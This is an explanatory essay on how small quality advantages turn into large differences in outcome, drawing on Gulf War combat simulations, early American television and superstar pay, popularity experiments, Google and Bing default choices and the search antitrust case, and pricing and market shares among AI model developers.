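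We can use the square law to roughly estimate from these losses how much the vehicles' relative effectiveness changed. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in the real battle. If the Iraqis had 86 and lost them all in the first simulation, each American vehicle was nearly 30 times as effective as an Iraqi one. With both mistakes corrected, they were about equally effective. The square law's conditions don't really hold here, so the exact ratios mean little, but the arithmetic alone would be unlikely to produce a change this large.

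The last row resembles the example of the army that arrives in two halves. Biddle spread the American force over about 30 kilometres, so that it reached the Iraqis a few vehicles at a time. American losses rose more than tenfold, even though the Americans kept all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes.

### Objections to Biddle

Biddle's simulated Iraqis were much better soldiers than the real ones. The Janus simulation gives every crew American standards of performance unless the user adds errors, and Biddle added only two. The "well dug in, warned" case therefore represents an almost perfect defence, and the real Iraqis would have needed far more than better digging and a warning to achieve it. Biddle acknowledged this in a note. The Army's own simulations improved the Iraqi positions less thoroughly, and American losses rose much less than in Biddle's.

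The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill alone would have been enough for the victory. Biddle answered this and several other objections in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Press's evidence for skill was the fight at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without losses. Biddle replied that defenders have often done that, whereas the coalition spent most of the ground war attacking prepared positions.

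Press's evidence for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks won easily even at close range. Biddle pointed out that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored only 4 to 11 hits but still destroyed four M1A1s. The American tank was not invulnerable, and a more accurate enemy might have destroyed many more.

Biddle also used the simulations to argue against Press that skill wasn't enough, but this part of the reply is less convincing because the simulated Iraqis could shoot as well as Americans. With neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, the simulated Americans lost 40 vehicles instead of 2. A low-technology American force might have done much better against the real Iraqi gunners. The comparison with 1967 is stronger evidence for Biddle, because the Israelis had a large advantage in skill but older weapons, and their loss rate was ten times higher.

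Press and Biddle disagree partly because they were explaining different things. Press asked why the war was one-sided, and either advantage may well have been enough to make it so. Biddle asked why the loss rate was ten times lower than in earlier one-sided wars, which is much harder to explain with factors that were already present in those wars.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle had relied almost entirely on one simulated battle and neglected airpower. They thought the coalition's better awareness of the battlefield explained more. Biddle replied that the simulations took up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that the Iraqis had fought just as clumsily against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. Even so, Biddle's theory is hard to test. When the Marines succeeded without advanced tanks, Biddle counted air supremacy as the advanced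 technology they needed. If almost any modern advantage counts as advanced technology, few battles from 1991 could be evidence against the theory.

Biddle generalized from the case, hypothesizing that modern weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make little difference between equally skilled ones. In Hirshleifer's formula, this would mean that better weapons raise m, the elasticity, for differences in skill. In 1997, Biddle went further and suspected that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had used American equipment as badly as they used their own. On that view, the coalition needed modern weapons and a large edge in skill, but not a technological edge. None of the simulations in the table tested this, because none gave the Iraqis American tanks.

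## Entertainers and television: cheap copying and the market for the best

One entertainer can take another's audience, although entertainers don't destroy each other as armies do. The number of seats in a theatre limits how far this can go. A slightly better singer can fill one hall a night, but people who can't get a ticket may go to hear someone else. Broadcasting and recording remove most of that limit, because one performance can reach a huge audience at little extra cost.

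*The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 article by the economist Sherwin Rosen, sets out a theory of how cheap copying affects incomes. Forty years later, the economist Felix Koenig tested the theory on the arrival of American television.

### Rosen's model

Rosen starts from the observation that quantity doesn't make up for quality. If two mediocre workers could do the job of one very good worker, nobody would pay the good one more than the other two combined. But listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than listening to one good one, as Koenig told the American Economic Association in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). Audiences therefore want the best performer they can get.

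The other condition is that performers can reach more people with little extra effort. A comedian works about as hard for 100 listeners as for 100,000, so the best one can serve nearly everyone who prefers her. Together, the two conditions make income rise faster than talent.

Suppose each of a town's 10,000 people goes to one show a week. Performer A is 5 percent better than performer B. Everyone will pay $10.50 to see A or $10 to see B, and chooses A if there is room. The table shows what happens as the maximum audience per show grows.

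| Audience limit per show | A's weekly income | B's weekly income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,500 | $10,000 | 1.05 |
| 5,000 | $52,500 | $50,000 | 1.05 |
| 8,000 | $84,000 | $20,000 | 4.2 |
| 9,500 | $99,750 | $5,000 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | $105,000 | $0 | no limit |

Up to 5,000, a higher limit helps both performers, so the setting is positive-sum. Above 5,000, every extra viewer for A is one fewer for B. At a limit of 8,000, the elasticity is already about 29, even though A is still only 5 percent better.

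Real markets have many performers and venues of many sizes. In the version of the model that Koenig (2021) uses in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, a theatre of size s with a performer of talent t earns revenue in proportion to (s × t)^(1/φ). The number φ is lower when large shows are easier to put on. Talent is worth more in a large theatre than in a small one, so the best performer ends up in the largest theatre, the second best in the second largest, and so on. Let α stand for how unequal the theatres are in size, and β for how unequal the performers are in talent. Pay is then proportional to

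t^((1 + α/β)/φ)

The exponent is the elasticity of pay with respect to talent. If all theatres are the same size and φ is 1, a performer with 10 percent more talent earns 10 percent more. If theatres vary in size as much as performers vary in talent, the elasticity is 2 and the better performer earns 21 percent more. A new technology that halves φ then raises the elasticity to 4 and the pay gap to 46 percent.

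Talent has no natural unit, so we can't check these elasticities directly. Koenig instead tested the model's predictions about changes in pay. When it becomes easier to reach a large audience, the highest incomes should grow most, and the gains should shrink quickly further down the pay scale. Middling performers should lose income, and some should leave the profession.

### American television in the 1940s and 1950s

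Early television created local stars. Recordings looked poor and stations had few ways to relay shows to each other, so most stations filmed live near their antennas. In *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages*, König (2020) compared a new station to a "giant local theatre" where a local entertainer could perform for the whole population. Before television, live shows reached 1,165 people on average, while the median station could reach about 75,000 households.

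The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed television stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in show business couldn't move a city up the list. Otherwise, stations might have opened where entertainers were already doing well, and a simple comparison of cities with and without television could mislead.

A licensing freeze provided a second comparison. In 1948 the commission discovered that an error in its model of how far signals travel had led to interference between neighbouring stations, and it stopped all licensing for four years. Some places that were next in line therefore went without television for reasons unrelated to their entertainers. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show good recordings from elsewhere, and filming moved to Los Angeles and New York.

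Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared changes in their pay between places that got a television station and places that did not. A local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were among the best-paid 1 percent of all American workers, from about 4 percent to 8 percent.

The gains shrank quickly below that level. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pay rose by about half, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The number fell between the 25th and 90th percentiles and rose at the very bottom. Employment in entertainment fell by about 13 percent where people could receive a television signal, including places that had no station of their own but could watch a neighbouring city's shows. This estimate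 also has a wide margin of error.

None of these changes occurred in places where the freeze had blocked a station. In the cities that got television, top pay did not rise among doctors, engineers and managers. By 1970, after local filming had declined, the effect on top entertainers had disappeared.

Korla Pandit was one of the entertainers who rose and fell with local television. He was an organist who pretended to be Indian and performed in a jewelled turban. He was a favourite on a Los Angeles station but did not become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at mall openings. Television had made him a local star by copying his performances cheaply, but as copying became even cheaper, his audience could watch stars from across the country.

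Live venues suffered most where they offered something similar to television. In a longer draft of the study, Koenig collected records from more than 4,000 county fairs. Spending at the fairs fell by about 5 percent when television arrived, although this estimate is noisy. Grandstand shows lost business, but sales of sweets and fairground rides held up.

### How much of the gain reached the performers

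The draft also shows that the stars' pay grew much less than their audiences. A new station roughly tripled the audience of the largest local shows and raised local entertainers' pay at the 99th percentile by about 20 percent. The elasticity of top pay with respect to audience size was only 0.17.

Television made the best performers much more valuable, but they needed at least two stations bidding for them to get much of that value. Where a station had no local competitor, top pay hardly rose. Star performers received about 22 cents of each extra dollar their shows brought in. The rest of the value they added went partly to the stations and partly to viewers, who got top entertainment more cheaply. Whoever owns the means of copying may therefore gain more from a performer's edge than the performer does.

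Koenig seems to have made a mistake in the draft when he estimated that larger audiences could explain two thirds of the growth in top entertainers' pay between 1939 and 2010. Audiences for major shows grew about 200-fold, and he apparently multiplied 200 by the elasticity of 0.17 to get a 34-fold rise in pay, compared with an actual rise of 50-fold. But an elasticity is an exponent, so the implied rise is 200^0.17, or about 2.5-fold, which would leave most of the growth unexplained by audience size alone.

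### Were the winners better?

Rosen assumed that stars earn more because they are more talented, even if only slightly. Koenig's evidence partly supports this. He found 59 television stars of 1949 in the 1940 census, where about 60 percent were already in the top tenth of earners and fewer than 5 percent were in the bottom tenth. Television mostly hired people who were already successful, but they might have owed that earlier success to luck or fame.

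The economist Moshe Adler disagreed with Rosen and doubted that stars need to be more talented than other artists (*Stardom and Talent*, 2005). In his theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others. This gives them a reason to follow whoever is already popular, so one of several equally good artists can become a star by chance.

Even very detailed career records can't settle the question. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) showed why in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*. Suppose many urns each start with one black ball and one red ball. You repeatedly draw a ball at random from each urn and put it back with another of the same colour. Some urns become mostly black and others mostly red, even though they all started the same.

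Suppose each coin in a set has its own fixed bias, and every bias from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. These coins produce exactly the same pattern of results as the urns, so no statistical test can tell them apart. If a black ball stands for a hit record, a long run of hits could come from lasting talent or from early luck that made later hits more likely. To separate the two, researchers have to run the same market more than once or assign early success at random.

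### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a market more than once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. The researchers divided the other visitors at random among eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. These visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

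Success was more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. It was also harder to predict, because the same song could get quite different market shares in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the page listed the songs in order of popularity. (Part of that increase may be due to people trying whatever is at the top of a list.)

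Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Between worlds, the best songs varied most in market share, while middling songs varied most in rank. You could identify some of the weakest songs from a single world's chart, but you couldn't tell which of two decent songs was better.

As with the two applicants for one job, a lopsided result in one world was weak evidence of an edge, because a different song could be the hit in another. "Quality" here means popularity with this audience, which is not the same as musical skill. Salganik and colleagues expected other people's choices to matter even more in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to the effect.

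In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later tried to create hits by showing visitors download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered, which suggests that a large enough edge in quality could overcome a bad start.

### Giving people early success at random

In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published experiments on four real websites, in which they gave some people an early success at random and watched what happened. They wanted to separate luck and imitation from quality that shows itself only gradually (Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*).

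Researchers donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Of the projects they supported, 70 percent attracted further donations. The figure for the others was 39 percent according to Gaskell, in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, and 35 percent according to SUNY. They also reported benefits from early ratings on the review site Epinions, awards on Wikipedia and signatures on the petition site Change.org.

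But larger gifts added little. Doubling the money didn't double the success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press release from University College London. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said that the initial boost was what mattered and that help had much more effect on people who started with very little. Perhaps the first donation shows that somebody takes a project seriously, and later ones add less information.

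This limits how much a lucky start can help someone. If doubling an early success less than doubles later success, the elasticity is below 1 and the lead shrinks with each round. Gelastopoulos and colleagues interpret the 2014 results similarly. They note that the early gifts multiplied people's rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time, so the gap in rates did not keep widening.

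The evidence on larger gifts is mixed, however. The original petition experiment found no significant effect on how fast people signed, possibly because it was too small. In 2016, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of starting signatures. Petitions that were given more signatures went on to attract more. Additional help can therefore matter, though returns may still diminish, with each extra signature adding less than the one before.

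Outside experiments, small differences in quality may also decide who gets early support, and feedback may then enlarge those differences, according to National Geographic. It adds that nobody looks at every Kickstarter project before choosing one, so merit often goes unexamined.

### What limits amplification by copying

In the example of the two performers, A won the whole audience only because everyone in town agreed she was better. If 60 percent preferred A and 40 percent preferred B, A would get 60 percent of the audience even if she could perform for everyone. Differences in taste also protected some early television performers from competition. Koenig found that few entertainers moved to cities with new stations, and he suggests that early shows drew on local events and had little appeal elsewhere.

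Limited attention can make success more or less unequal. People who don't have time to compare everything may copy each other's choices, as they did in Music Lab, which makes success more unequal but less closely tied to quality. Limited attention can also spread success across performers, because even a performer who can reach an unlimited number of people can fill only some of their hours. Someone who watched performer A's show on Monday may prefer performer B's on Tuesday.

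Copying also stops being cheap when capacity runs short. A fairground ride has a fixed number of seats however good it is, which is one reason the rides survived television. Even broadcasting had limited capacity, and the 1948 freeze began because stations were interfering with each other's signals. Copies of an AI worker are likewise limited by the chips available to run them.

B may also be able to copy for free. The table kept ticket prices fixed, but once A can serve all 10,000 people, B would rather cut the price almost to zero than lose the whole audience. Since people value A's show at only 50 cents more than B's, A can charge no more than about 50 cents. She still gets the entire audience, but she earns $5,000 a week, less than half what she made when each show could hold only 1,000 people.

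## Google and Bing: switching costs, defaults and habit

The audience in the last section could freely choose a different performer every week, but most customers already have a supplier, and switching takes some money, time or thought. Internet search is a good case for studying how much this matters. Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, a US court has examined how it kept that share, and economists have paid people to use its rival Bing to see whether they would return to Google.

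### When a better product is worth the move

A well-informed user moves to a better supplier only if

quality gain per month × months of use > cost of moving

Suppose a user values her email service at $10 a month and a rival's at $10.50, so the rival is 5 percent better. She expects to keep whichever she picks for 24 months, and switching would take an afternoon that she values at $20. She stays because switching would gain her only 24 × $0.50 = $12. If every user were like her, none would switch. If their switching costs were instead spread evenly between $0 and $40, the 30 percent with costs below $12 would switch.

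Suppose her supplier won its customers years ago by being better and has since fallen behind. It will keep all the users like her until the rival is better by more than $20/24, or about 83 cents a month, an edge of over 8 percent. If the two services are equally good, it can charge her up to 83 cents a month more than the rival does, and so still profit from an edge it no longer has.

But switching costs don't create a lead. If two suppliers each have half the users and one becomes 5 percent better, switching costs keep the split equal. New users have no switching costs, so they pick the better product. If a tenth of users leave the market each year and newcomers replace them, a better rival that starts with no users has 41 percent of the market after five years.

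How long the edge lasts matters as much as its size. If the user expects her current supplier to catch up in six months, she gains only $3 by switching. A short lead wins few existing customers unless switching is very easy, so the next section looks at how easily firms change AI suppliers.

### Defaults and payments

Changing search engines takes about a minute, and Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away". But the rule above assumes that people compare the options, and many just use the *default*, the search engine their browser or phone uses unless they change it.

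In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises his findings. For more than a decade, Google had made deals with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to be their default search engine. It paid these partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and it paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

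Mehta found that habit, Google's brand and the trouble of choosing led most people to use Google wherever it was the default. Google handled 94.9 percent of searches on mobile devices and Bing 1.3 percent. Bing did better on desktop computers, where it is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and where Mehta judged its quality comparable to Google's.

The size of the payments shows that Google valued the defaults, but not how many people would have chosen Google anyway.

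### Paying people to use Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Americans recruited through the survey site Prolific in spring 2024. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google. They all used desktop or laptop computers, and they were younger, more educated and better paid than American adults in general.

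The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. They asked one group of 149 to choose a default search engine and guided them through the settings. This removed the effort of switching and made users consider it, but Bing's share of the group's searches rose only from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. Very few people had been meaning to switch but hadn't got round to it.

The researchers offered a much larger group money to use Bing for two weeks. Excluding people who saw an altered version of Bing, its share was 31 percent among those offered $1, 64 percent at $10 and 74 percent at $25. So a dollar could outweigh the preference of nearly a third of Google users, while about a quarter wouldn't switch for $25.

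After the two weeks, the researchers asked everyone in this group to choose again, with no payment. About a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. In the last week of the experiment, Bing still had 22 percent of searches in the group, including those by people who had refused the money, compared with 2.5 percent among those who had only made a choice. Both groups had chosen freely, so the difference must come from having used Bing. Of the people who stayed and answered an exit survey, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

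The researchers offered another 136 people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and did not remind them to change back. Bing's share in this group fell from 73 percent to 44 percent after two weeks and levelled off at about 40 percent. When asked why they were still using Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep it.

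Part of the gap between 40 and 22 percent arose because more people accepted the two-day offer, so forgetfulness can't explain all of it. Among those who accepted, Bing's final share was 46 percent in the two-day group and 35 percent in the two-week group.

The researchers also tested how much people care about the quality of results. For about half of those offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell from about 24 percent of searches to 8 percent, and people rated Bing lower. Yet Bing's later share among those who had accepted the offer was only 3.4 percentage points lower, and the estimate is consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of about 9 points. The ratings suggest that Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

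Bing users did not show the same pattern. Google's share rose to 18 percent among 32 Bing users who had to choose a search engine, and it was 16 percent among 33 others whom the researchers had first paid to try Google. Bing users seem to have already known what Google was like, though these groups are very small.

### Habit, inattention, beliefs and data

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a version of the switching rule to these results. In their model, people switch only if they are paying attention and *expect* an improvement that outweighs the switching cost.

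The estimated switching cost was only 0.4 cents per two weeks of use, or a one-off cost of about 60 cents for someone who expects to keep a search engine for six years. Inattention mattered far more, since 34 percent of users never reconsidered their default. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and trying Bing reduced this by only 21 cents. That reduction still changed many people's choice, because so many were close to indifferent.

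The table shows the model's predictions for the American desktop market. The last column gives the change, in dollars, in consumer surplus, which here means the value users get from search.

| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| No switching costs or inattention | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Accurate beliefs about quality | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| All of the above | 75.8% | $5.92 |
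| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

Google leads Bing by about 8 to 1, and would still lead by about 3 to 1 if everyone were attentive and well informed, because most people prefer it. Of the frictions that enlarge this lead, mistaken beliefs have the largest effect. Defaults help those beliefs persist because people who start with Google never find out what Bing is like.

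Removing switching costs and inattention alone would slightly raise Google's share, because more Edge users would leave Bing than Chrome users would leave Google. Almost all of the $5.47 gain comes from Edge users, who would each gain about $42 a year. The people who lose most from ignoring their default are therefore those who have Bing but would prefer Google.

The table has no separate row for habit because the experiment couldn't fully separate getting used to Bing from learning that it was good. When the researchers modelled the learning as habit instead, the predicted market shares barely changed.

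The estimate for shared data comes from Bing's records of 43,991 new search terms. As more people searched for a term, Bing got better at choosing the top result, but each additional search helped less. With all of Google's data, people would click Bing's top result in 24.8 percent of searches, up from 23.5 percent. Allcott and colleagues regard this estimate as the most speculative part of their work. If it is right, Google's larger amount of data does little to keep Bing behind on desktop computers.

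### The court's remedies

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI assistants, and from paying partners on the condition that they keep its products in place for more than a year. The six-year order also requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to sell them search results and advertisements for a limited period.

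Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for defaults. Banning the payments might have made Google richer, because Apple and others would probably have kept the best search engine as their default without being paid for it. A ban might also have badly hurt smaller firms such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mehta cited an earlier version of the experiment as evidence that users would be harmed if Bing became the default everywhere. He added that companies building AI chatbots now had the money and technology to compete with Google, which made it less risky to let the payments continue.

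He also rejected choice screens, partly because they had changed little in Europe, where one study estimated that Google's share fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

Mehta was less persuaded by the experiment's result on data. He pointed out that it covered only desktop search, where Bing was already good, and that Bing might improve more on phones. He also expected smaller search engines to benefit most. These are reasonable objections, since Bing's records can't show what Google's data would do for a company with hardly any of its own. But better results won't win such a company many users if people never try its search engine, and the order does little to get them to.

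Both sides appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the finding and argues that it competed on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

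### Can an early lead lock in a market?

Mehta's case for sharing data rests on a feedback loop, in which more users give a search engine more data, the data improves its results, and better results attract more users. Such a loop can create a gap as well as preserve one, while switching costs can only preserve one. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1989), presents a well-known model of these loops.

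In the model, people arrive in random order and each adopts one of two technologies, A or B. Half prefer A to begin with and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that a railway track gauge, for example, is more useful when more connecting lines have it.

Suppose each person choosing between technologies A and B values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of that technology. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the lead changes by chance. But if A gets 21 adopters ahead, its popularity adds 2.1 more than B's, which outweighs the difference of 2 in taste. Everyone who arrives after that chooses A. B is just as likely to win this way. On average it takes 21², or 441, adopters for one of them to get that far ahead.

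If A becomes 5 percent better, its admirers value it at 10.5 and everyone else values it at 8.4. A now needs a lead of only 17 to take over, while B needs 26. In this random walk, A's chance of reaching its required lead first is 26/(17 + 26), or about 60 percent. The quality edge helps A a good deal, with an elasticity of nearly 9, but the worse technology still takes the whole market about 40 percent of the time.

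However, both technologies survive if the loop is too weak. In this example, that would happen if the benefit of popularity never exceeded 1, because it could not outweigh anyone's taste. Desktop search seems closer to that case. When Allcott and colleagues added the data loop to their model, it increased the effect of other changes on market shares by only about 1 percent.

Arthur concluded that a market could get stuck with an inferior technology. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which beat the supposedly better Betamax. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that this was possible in theory but argued that nobody had convincingly documented a harmful case. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came largely from poorly controlled tests, and that August Dvorak had probably been involved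 in the best-known one. A more careful test in 1956 gave no good reason to retrain typists. They also argued that VHS had a real advantage because its tapes could record for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued, more generally, that the owner of a technology much better than the one people use can make money by helping them switch. In the search experiment, about a third of those who accepted a $10 offer became lasting converts, at a cost of roughly $30 each. Microsoft already gives regular Bing users rewards worth up to $10 a month. A large public offer might do worse than the experiment, though, since people could open several accounts to collect the money.

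The findings on search engines partly support Liebowitz and Margolis. About three quarters of desktop users would choose Google even if they were attentive and well informed, and the frictions cost the average user only about $6 a year. That figure leaves out any harm to advertisers and any improvements that stronger competition would have brought. The frictions matter much more to Microsoft, because without them Bing's share of desktop search would more than double.

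## Competition among AI developers: small quality leads and changing market shares

Most people who search with Google never compare it with Bing, but companies that buy AI models have more reason to shop around. They usually pay by the *token*, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word, and some spend thousands of dollars per employee each month. Programmers can often switch models by changing a setting. The developer with the best model could therefore take the whole market, even with a small lead. But if customers can leave that easily, the developer can't charge them much.

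### Winning every sale for a small profit

Suppose developers A and B sell to companies that want 100 million tasks done each year. Each task done by B's model is worth $1.00 to the buyer. A's model is 5 percent better, so each task it does is worth $1.05. Both models cost 20 cents per task to run, both developers have already paid for training, and buyers care only about value minus price.

B can't charge less than 20 cents without losing money. At that price, a buyer gains 80 cents from using B. A can therefore charge almost 25 cents and still win every sale. Economists call this *limit pricing*, because A charges the highest price that keeps its rival out. A makes about 5 cents per task, the amount by which its model is better.

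| A's edge | A's market share | A's highest price | A's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 cents | $0 |
| 1% | 100% | 21 cents | $1 million |
| 5% | 100% | 25 cents | $5 million |
| 10% | 100% | 30 cents | $10 million |

Even the slightest edge wins the whole market, but profit grows only in proportion to the edge. The performer who could reach her whole town for free was in the same position. Although A has all the customers, it has very little power over them, because they would all switch to B if A raised its price above 25 cents.

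A better model can also lose if it costs more to run. If A's model costs 30 cents to run and B's still costs 20, A can offer buyers a gain of at most 75 cents and B can offer 80, so B takes the market with the worse model. A wins when the task is valuable enough. A 5 percent edge on a $100 task is worth $5, which more than covers the extra 10 cents. At these costs, A wins the tasks that are worth more than $2 with B's model, and B wins the rest.

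The real market seems to divide in a similar way. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, tracks AI spending by the American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and bill payment. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) found that engineering teams, which use AI mainly for coding, made up 72 percent of October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects it to rely on cheaper, faster models.

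Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that a model's quality has to justify its price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that businesses adopted Anthropic's high-end model, Fable, more slowly than expected. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, writes that Kharazian blamed the model's cost and strict data storage requirements.

### What happens to prices when rivals catch up

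Under limit pricing, A's price depends on how good the next-best model is. Once a rival matches A, the price should fall to the cost of running the model, and it should keep falling as that cost does. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects model prices from 2020 to 2026. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Google charged 10 cents, one three-hundredth as much, for a model that did better on most tests.

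Prices for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a similar pattern. In late 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, for 55 cents. Du concluded that OpenAI's high price had come from market power and not from cost, since otherwise nobody could profitably charge 55 cents. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit and that o1 was about as cheap to run as R1, and the prices alone don't establish either. The premium returned when OpenAI released o3 at $10. So a developer may be able to charge a high price for a new ability, but only until a competitor offers it too.

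Du also found no clear downward trend in the prices of top models. This is less informative than it sounds, because Du defined a top model as one that costs more than $5 per million tokens. A model whose price fell below that threshold would have left the group.

Large price cuts by the American leaders came later. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the American labs had not visibly lost customers to cheap Chinese models, and suggested that this was why they had not yet cut prices broadly. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September 2026, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just announced a series of cuts. The average price Ramp's customers paid had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents. Part of this drop probably came from firms choosing cheaper models, since some had made standard models the default for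 all their staff.

### Who has the customers?

In mid-2023, fewer than 1 percent of American businesses in Ramp's data paid for Anthropic's products, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The table shows later figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and from Kharazian's November update. The last column is calculated from the others. In October 2026, for example, the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both.

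| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay for any AI | Pay both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 5.3% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

Anthropic took the lead in the April figures, which Ramp published in May 2026. Over the year it gained about 30 percentage points, but OpenAI gained too. Anthropic won some firms that had not paid for AI before and became a second supplier to many others.

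Some of the later growth may only reflect a change in how Ramp counts. Kitson puts Anthropic at 41 percent and OpenAI at 39 percent in May, which would mean that both gained about seven points in a single month.

OpenAI then regained ground on Anthropic in spending, but not in the share of firms paying for its products. Kitson reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic, yet Anthropic's lead among paying firms widened from about two percentage points in April to four in August. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, cites weekly spending figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In the week of 7 September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Among Ramp's customers, token spending in October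 rose 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which was slow by the company's standards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because several of Anthropic's models had disappointed users just as OpenAI released an impressive one, though some people blamed a summer lull. If he is right, a change in relative quality slowed Anthropic's sales growth within months but came nowhere near making its customers leave all at once.

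None of these figures covers the whole market. Ramp's index covers more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology, and misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and large companies that use other payment systems. It also counts a firm that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays millions.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, and more than half of its traffic comes from outside the United States. Ramp estimates the use of open models from the share of its business customers that use any routing service, which was only 3.6 percent. Counting tokens also gives cheap models a lot of weight, because a model that costs a twentieth as much per token needs 20 times the tokens to bring in the same revenue.

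### Why the concentration figures disagree

Economists often summarise market shares with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

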